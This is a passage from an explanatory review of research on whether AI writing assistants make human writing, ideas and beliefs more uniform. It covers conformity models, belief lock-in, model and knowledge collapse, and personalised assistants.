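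None of these counts measures variety, because the spread of a word can make texts less alike. If 2% of articles contain "underscore", there is about a 4% chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen articles contains it. If 20% contain it, that chance is 32%. The word's further spread makes articles more similar in this respect only after more than half of them contain it.

Writing becomes less varied when one word replaces several. If some reporters used to write "stressed", others "pointed out" and others "insisted", and they all now write "emphasised", their articles have become more alike. But counting uses of "emphasised" doesn't show whether it has replaced the other words or is being used alongside them. Juzek similarly argues that the same ideas can become popular in dozens of languages without the languages as a whole converging.

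### Variety on the web and in print

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured variety in monthly samples of newly published English websites from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the longest paragraph from each page. In months with more AI text, the paragraphs were more similar in content (a correlation of 0.47). AI-written or AI-assisted pages had an average similarity of 0.070 to one another, compared with 0.053 for the rest. Both scores are low because random web pages have little in common.

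This correlation could mean that AI narrows what people say, but it could also reflect what people use AI for. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on about one in ten .com pages and about one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. Companies may use AI mainly for product descriptions and marketing, which would resemble each other even if people wrote them. The share of AI text also rose over the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose at the same time.

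Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in style, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed believed that AI was replacing individual styles with a uniform voice. The study doesn't establish that this belief is wrong. The correlation for style was 0.24, in the direction people expected, and with only 33 months of data it isn't clearly different from the correlation of 0.47 for content.

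This may not conflict with Sourati and colleagues, who found that style became more uniform while content stayed largely unchanged. They compared the content of each text only with that of its own rewrite, which doesn't measure whether different texts became more alike. They measured style in three collections, each containing one type of text. A sample of the whole web mixes recipes, legal notices and blog posts, whose differences in style could easily hide a modest convergence within each type.

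Studies of news have mostly found little change. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer et al., 2025) found more AI-style words in 2024 but no loss of lexical diversity. Two of its three diversity measures barely changed, and the third rose. But all three depend on how often a text repeats its own words, so they could miss articles becoming more like each other.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared the grammar and vocabulary of *New York Times* articles from two different years with text from older and newer models. The newspaper's writing had changed little, but the newer, tuned models produced less varied text than the older ones. A loss of variety in models therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to published writing. The newspaper's reporters may have used AI very little, or its editors may have removed the signs of it.

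AI may also make the wording of people's writing more varied while making their ideas more alike. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose this in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*. They examined the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. If they are right, researchers would find more variety in those statements by counting different words, but homogenisation by comparing the applicants' ideas.

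## Whether similarity compounds over time and when it is a harm

A small convergence in people's writing could stay small or grow over time. It could grow if writers pick up an assistant's habits, developers train the next assistant on the writers' text, and that assistant passes on a narrower range of styles. Researchers haven't followed writers for long enough to find out whether this happens, so the arguments rest mostly on mathematical models.

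### Two writers and an assistant

Thejaswi and colleagues represent style as a set of frequencies, such as how often a writer introduces a contrast with "but" instead of "however". At each step, the writer's frequency *p* changes according to

new *p* = (1 − α) × *p* + α × [(1 − λ) × *r* + λ × *q*]

Here *r* is the frequency the writer would prefer and *q* is the assistant's. Conformity, λ, runs from 0 for a writer who ignores the assistant to 1 for one who copies it. The expression in square brackets is the style the writer is moving towards, and α sets how quickly they approach it.

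Asha, from the earlier example, prefers "but" 80% of the time, and Ben 20%. Both have a conformity of one half, and both use an assistant that chooses "but" at a fixed rate of 80%. Asha already writes like the assistant, so she stays at 80%. Ben settles at 50%, halfway between his own preference and the assistant's rate. His change halves the gap between them, from 60 percentage points to 30.

Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the assistant on Asha's and Ben's writing, weighted equally. The assistant drifts to 0.5, while Asha settles at 0.65 and Ben at 0.35. The gap between them is still 0.3, but they now share the burden of conforming.

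With personalised assistants, each writer has a separate model, which learns partly from that writer's text and partly from everyone's:

| Assistant | Asha | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Shared and fixed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shared and retrained | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Personalised, two-thirds from the writer's own text | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Personalised, entirely from the writer's own text | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

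Retraining leaves the gap unchanged only because Asha and Ben conform equally. Suppose Asha's conformity is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. With a fixed assistant at 0.5, they settle at 0.53 and 0.23, a gap of 0.30. With retraining, Asha's text mostly reproduces the assistant's own habits, so Ben supplies most of the independent input. The assistant drifts towards him, to 0.26, and pulls Asha down to about 0.31. Ben ends at about 0.21, so the gap shrinks to 0.11.

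Retraining doesn't always have this effect. If the fixed assistant had started at 0.2, the gap would have been only 0.06, and retraining would have widened it. In simulations of 100 writers whose conformity varied, Thejaswi and colleagues found the least diversity with a retrained shared model, more with a fixed one and the most with personalised ones. They point out that which of the two shared models leaves less diversity depends on the starting values they chose.

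### Why similarity levels off in the model

In all of these cases, the gap between the writers stabilizes above zero because each writer's preferred style, *r*, never changes and keeps pulling them back toward it.

Whether similarity compounds depends largely on this assumption. If Ben grows used to writing "but" half the time, that may become his new preference, and the fixed assistant will then pull him further. If both writers' preferences shifted to match their habits after each round, the gap would halve every time, from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15, and would be below 0.02 after five rounds. Something similar could happen between generations if children learned to write from text that adults had written with an assistant.

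Some evidence suggests that people keep habits they pick up from an assistant. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report signs of AI influence in human speech, although some speakers may have been reading text that a model helped write. A few of the experiments on idea generation also found that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using the AI. But people may pick up a word without coming to prefer it, and nobody has measured how fast preferences change.

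### Lock-in of beliefs

Feedback can affect beliefs as well as style. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and models could become increasingly confident in a shared false belief. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from their own imprecise measurements. An AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, which each person then uses to update their own estimate.

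The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. A user treats the AI's answer as independent, although her own earlier estimate went into it. She becomes more confident, the AI picks up her new confidence, and the process repeats. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

users × *a* × *h* > 1

where *a* is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and *h* is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

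With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the group to lock in, which seems a low bar. But an AI that learns from more people may give each of them less weight. If it gave each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, the group would lock in only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of information work against lock-in.

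They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, given opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. The group ended near one extreme on each of four topics. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the copies received no new evidence, and people may not be swayed as easily as language models are.

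The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations by 167,062 people on a site offering access to ChatGPT. In messages about morality, politics or religion, the variety of concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, the effect on the study's main measure was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

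The researchers say they aren't certain why variety dropped. A new version could change what people ask about without having learned anything from their earlier messages. Making a narrower set of requests is also very different from holding a false belief that evidence can't change.

### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when developers train models on text that other models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues first formalised it and demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a small language model, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). Researchers still don't agree on a general definition.

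One cause is that training data is only a sample. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one text out of 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 of its texts. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is about 37%, and the next model is then unlikely to use it. Common phrases almost never disappear this way, so rare phrases tend to be lost first.

Whether model collapse happens outside the laboratory depends on what the training data includes besides model-generated text. Developers can keep older human text, which slowed the loss in the simulations of repeated training described earlier, and people continue to write new text. Model collapse is also a change in models, so it affects people's writing only to the extent that they accept what those models suggest.

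Feedback can also happen without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) examines models that search the web before answering. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made, then write an article about its choices in her own words. A model that later finds the article will treat it as a human opinion, and software for detecting AI text won't flag it. The same thing can happen when journalists all rely on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

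Knowledge collapse is a progressive narrowing of what people know or can easily find out. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people choosing between traditional ways of learning and a cheaper AI that favours mainstream information. When the AI costs 20% less, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. That figure comes from the model's default settings and isn't an estimate for any real population. Peterson also notes that people, unlike AI models, can deliberately look for unusual sources if they think it's worth the effort.

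Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe a similar danger with a different cause in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. An AI that gives good personal advice gives them less reason to make that effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort sharply, shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice remains good.

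*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how sharply people cut back, and that the model assumes AI can't create general knowledge of its own. The second assumption looks especially weak now. People may also respond when the AI gives them bad answers. In a simulation by Collins and colleagues, described in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a population gained from being able to copy an AI only if people could override it and learn for themselves after a bad answer.

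These accounts propose different mechanisms, but in each the outcome depends on how much independent input people keep supplying and how much weight that input gets. Evidence that an assistant makes one batch of essays more alike is little help in estimating either.

### The argument that homogenisation is a harm

Similarity isn't bad in itself, a point *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes about models' output. For example, it harms nobody if two strangers both begin their emails with "I hope you're well". The argument for harm is that variety benefits other people but each writer gains by conforming, so writers will conform more than is good for everyone.

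The claim that variety benefits others has reasonable support. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) draws on a model by Joseph Henrich in which skills improve across generations because people copy them imperfectly. Most copies are worse than the original, but if they vary enough, a few are better, and the next generation can copy those. Sourati and colleagues likewise argue that groups need differences in language, perspective and reasoning to be creative.

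Most of this support concerns skills and ideas, while Thejaswi and colleagues model wording. A group doesn't obviously solve problems better because some members write "but" and others write "however". Differences in wording can still be useful, for example as clues to a writer's mental health, which AI rewriting may remove, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that uniform AI output can give people material to recombine into something new, so less variety now doesn't necessarily mean less later.

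It is easier to believe that writers benefit from conforming. Readers in the UK study of political opinions judged writers to be clearer and better educated when AI had written the paragraph. Sourati told USC Dornsife that even people who don't use AI may feel pressure to write like those who do, because that style comes to seem more credible.

Thejaswi and colleagues show how these two premises lead to too much conformity. In their model, a writer gains *b* from being close to the assistant's standard style, loses *c* from departing from their own, and values standing out from other writers at θ. If everyone is alike in these respects, each writer chooses

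conformity = (*b* − θ) / (*b* − θ + *c*)

The level of conformity that would be best for the whole group is given by the same formula with 2θ in place of θ, because when one writer stands out, the others also stand out more from that writer. If the difference on the top line is negative, conformity is zero.

The researchers define the **price of monoculture** as diversity at the group's best level divided by diversity at the level writers choose. The table takes *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and compares the writers' total well-being with what it would be if nobody conformed:

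| Value of standing out (θ) | Conformity chosen | Best for the group | Price of monoculture | Writers' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | As high as possible |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.25 | Higher, with 89% of the possible gain |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | Lower |

In the middle row, the group's best level of diversity is more than twice the level it reaches, yet writers still get most of the benefit that conforming could give them. A high price of monoculture therefore doesn't mean that people are much worse off. These results depend on θ, which nobody has measured for real writers.

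The formulas also assume that each writer's difference from the assistant is unrelated to other writers' differences. If two writers both use "but" less than the assistant does, and the one closer to the assistant conforms further, the gap between the two writers widens. The other writer becomes more distinctive, so conformity can help the people it was expected to hurt.

### What readers and second-language writers gain

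The model counts clarity as a benefit only to the writer, but a clear email also saves its reader time. Thejaswi and colleagues discuss adding readers to the model, and note that the loss from conformity would be larger if readers value variety. They don't include what readers gain from familiar, well-organised writing. If that gain is large enough, writers conform too little. This seems likely for safety instructions and tax forms, and much less likely for novels.

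People writing in a second language may gain the most from an assistant, because it can save them time, as it did for the Indian participants, and make them sound more like native speakers. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of researchers' first languages became weaker when a model rewrote their abstracts. This is a loss if we count it as homogenisation, but a researcher whose reviewers keep complaining about her English may welcome it.

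The same people may also lose the most. In the two-writer example, a fixed assistant changed only Ben's style, because his was the unusual one. He may gain the credibility Asha already had but lose his distinctive voice, while she keeps hers. Whether he is better off depends on how much he valued that voice, so his opinion should count for more than a diversity score.

Languages also became more standard long before AI. Stuff (2026) notes that migration, cities and mass media have been weakening regional accents in the United States, while American English has spread abroad. This history makes it harder to blame AI for every convergence, and it suggests that a culture can survive a good deal of standardisation, though something may still have been lost. An assistant also differs from a printing press or a television because it composes sentences as well as distributing them.

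### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

In a September 2026 *Nature* feature, the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi argues that culture resists too much sameness because people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's (reported by 刘, 2026, in *AI与人*). He adds that new small-scale cultures keep appearing even as the number of languages falls.

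There are signs that people are changing how they write to avoid sounding like AI. Fortune (2025) reports that many academics consciously avoid words associated with AI. In a survey by the company Use.AI, 39% of people said they had changed their writing for this reason, according to TechRadar's *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*, though a vendor's survey is weak evidence. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in research abstracts from spring 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI use.

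Writers avoiding these words could explain that fall, but newer models may also use them less. If writers all drop the same few famous words but keep the sentence patterns, they will sound less like AI but almost as much like each other as before.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like their own writing. The edits moved the texts towards each person's own style, but the results were still much closer to the model's (*g* = 1.43, where *g* is an effect size similar to *d*). A person's edited text was also more like other people's edited texts than like that person's own unaided writing.

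The participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they wrote without help. They may have been right about the aspects of style that mattered to them, since the researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to recognise authors, which may respond to habits that people don't notice or care about. But if writers can't tell how much their style has changed, their wish to sound like themselves will limit conformity less than Thejaswi and colleagues assume in their model.

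### What personalised assistants would change

Personalised assistants could preserve much of the variety in style. In the simulations, diversity ended near its starting level when each assistant learned only from its own user, and at about a third of that level when every assistant learned from the whole population. Diversity dipped in the early steps even with personalised assistants, because the assistants all started the same and needed time to learn from their users.

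The simulated writers had fixed preferences that the assistants could learn. But if a student has always written with AI, all her writing already contains the model's habits, and an assistant trained on it may preserve those habits as her personal style.

Personalising style wouldn't necessarily vary the content. An assistant could match Ben's vocabulary and still suggest the same three arguments about social media that it suggests to Asha. Learning his interests as well might help, but in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, the computational social scientist Sandra Matz warns that AI tends to play it safe within a user's preferences. Ben might stay different from Asha but become more predictable.

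Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But by their own formula, lock-in is harder with a single user, because *a* × *h* must exceed 1, so either the user or the AI has to give the other's belief more weight than its own. An assistant designed to agree with its user might still meet that condition. Many people could then each become stuck in a different false belief, and measuring diversity would not reveal the problem.

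Personalisation also does not remove the rewards for conforming. If reviewers and employers prefer the standard style, Ben can tell his assistant to ignore how he normally writes.
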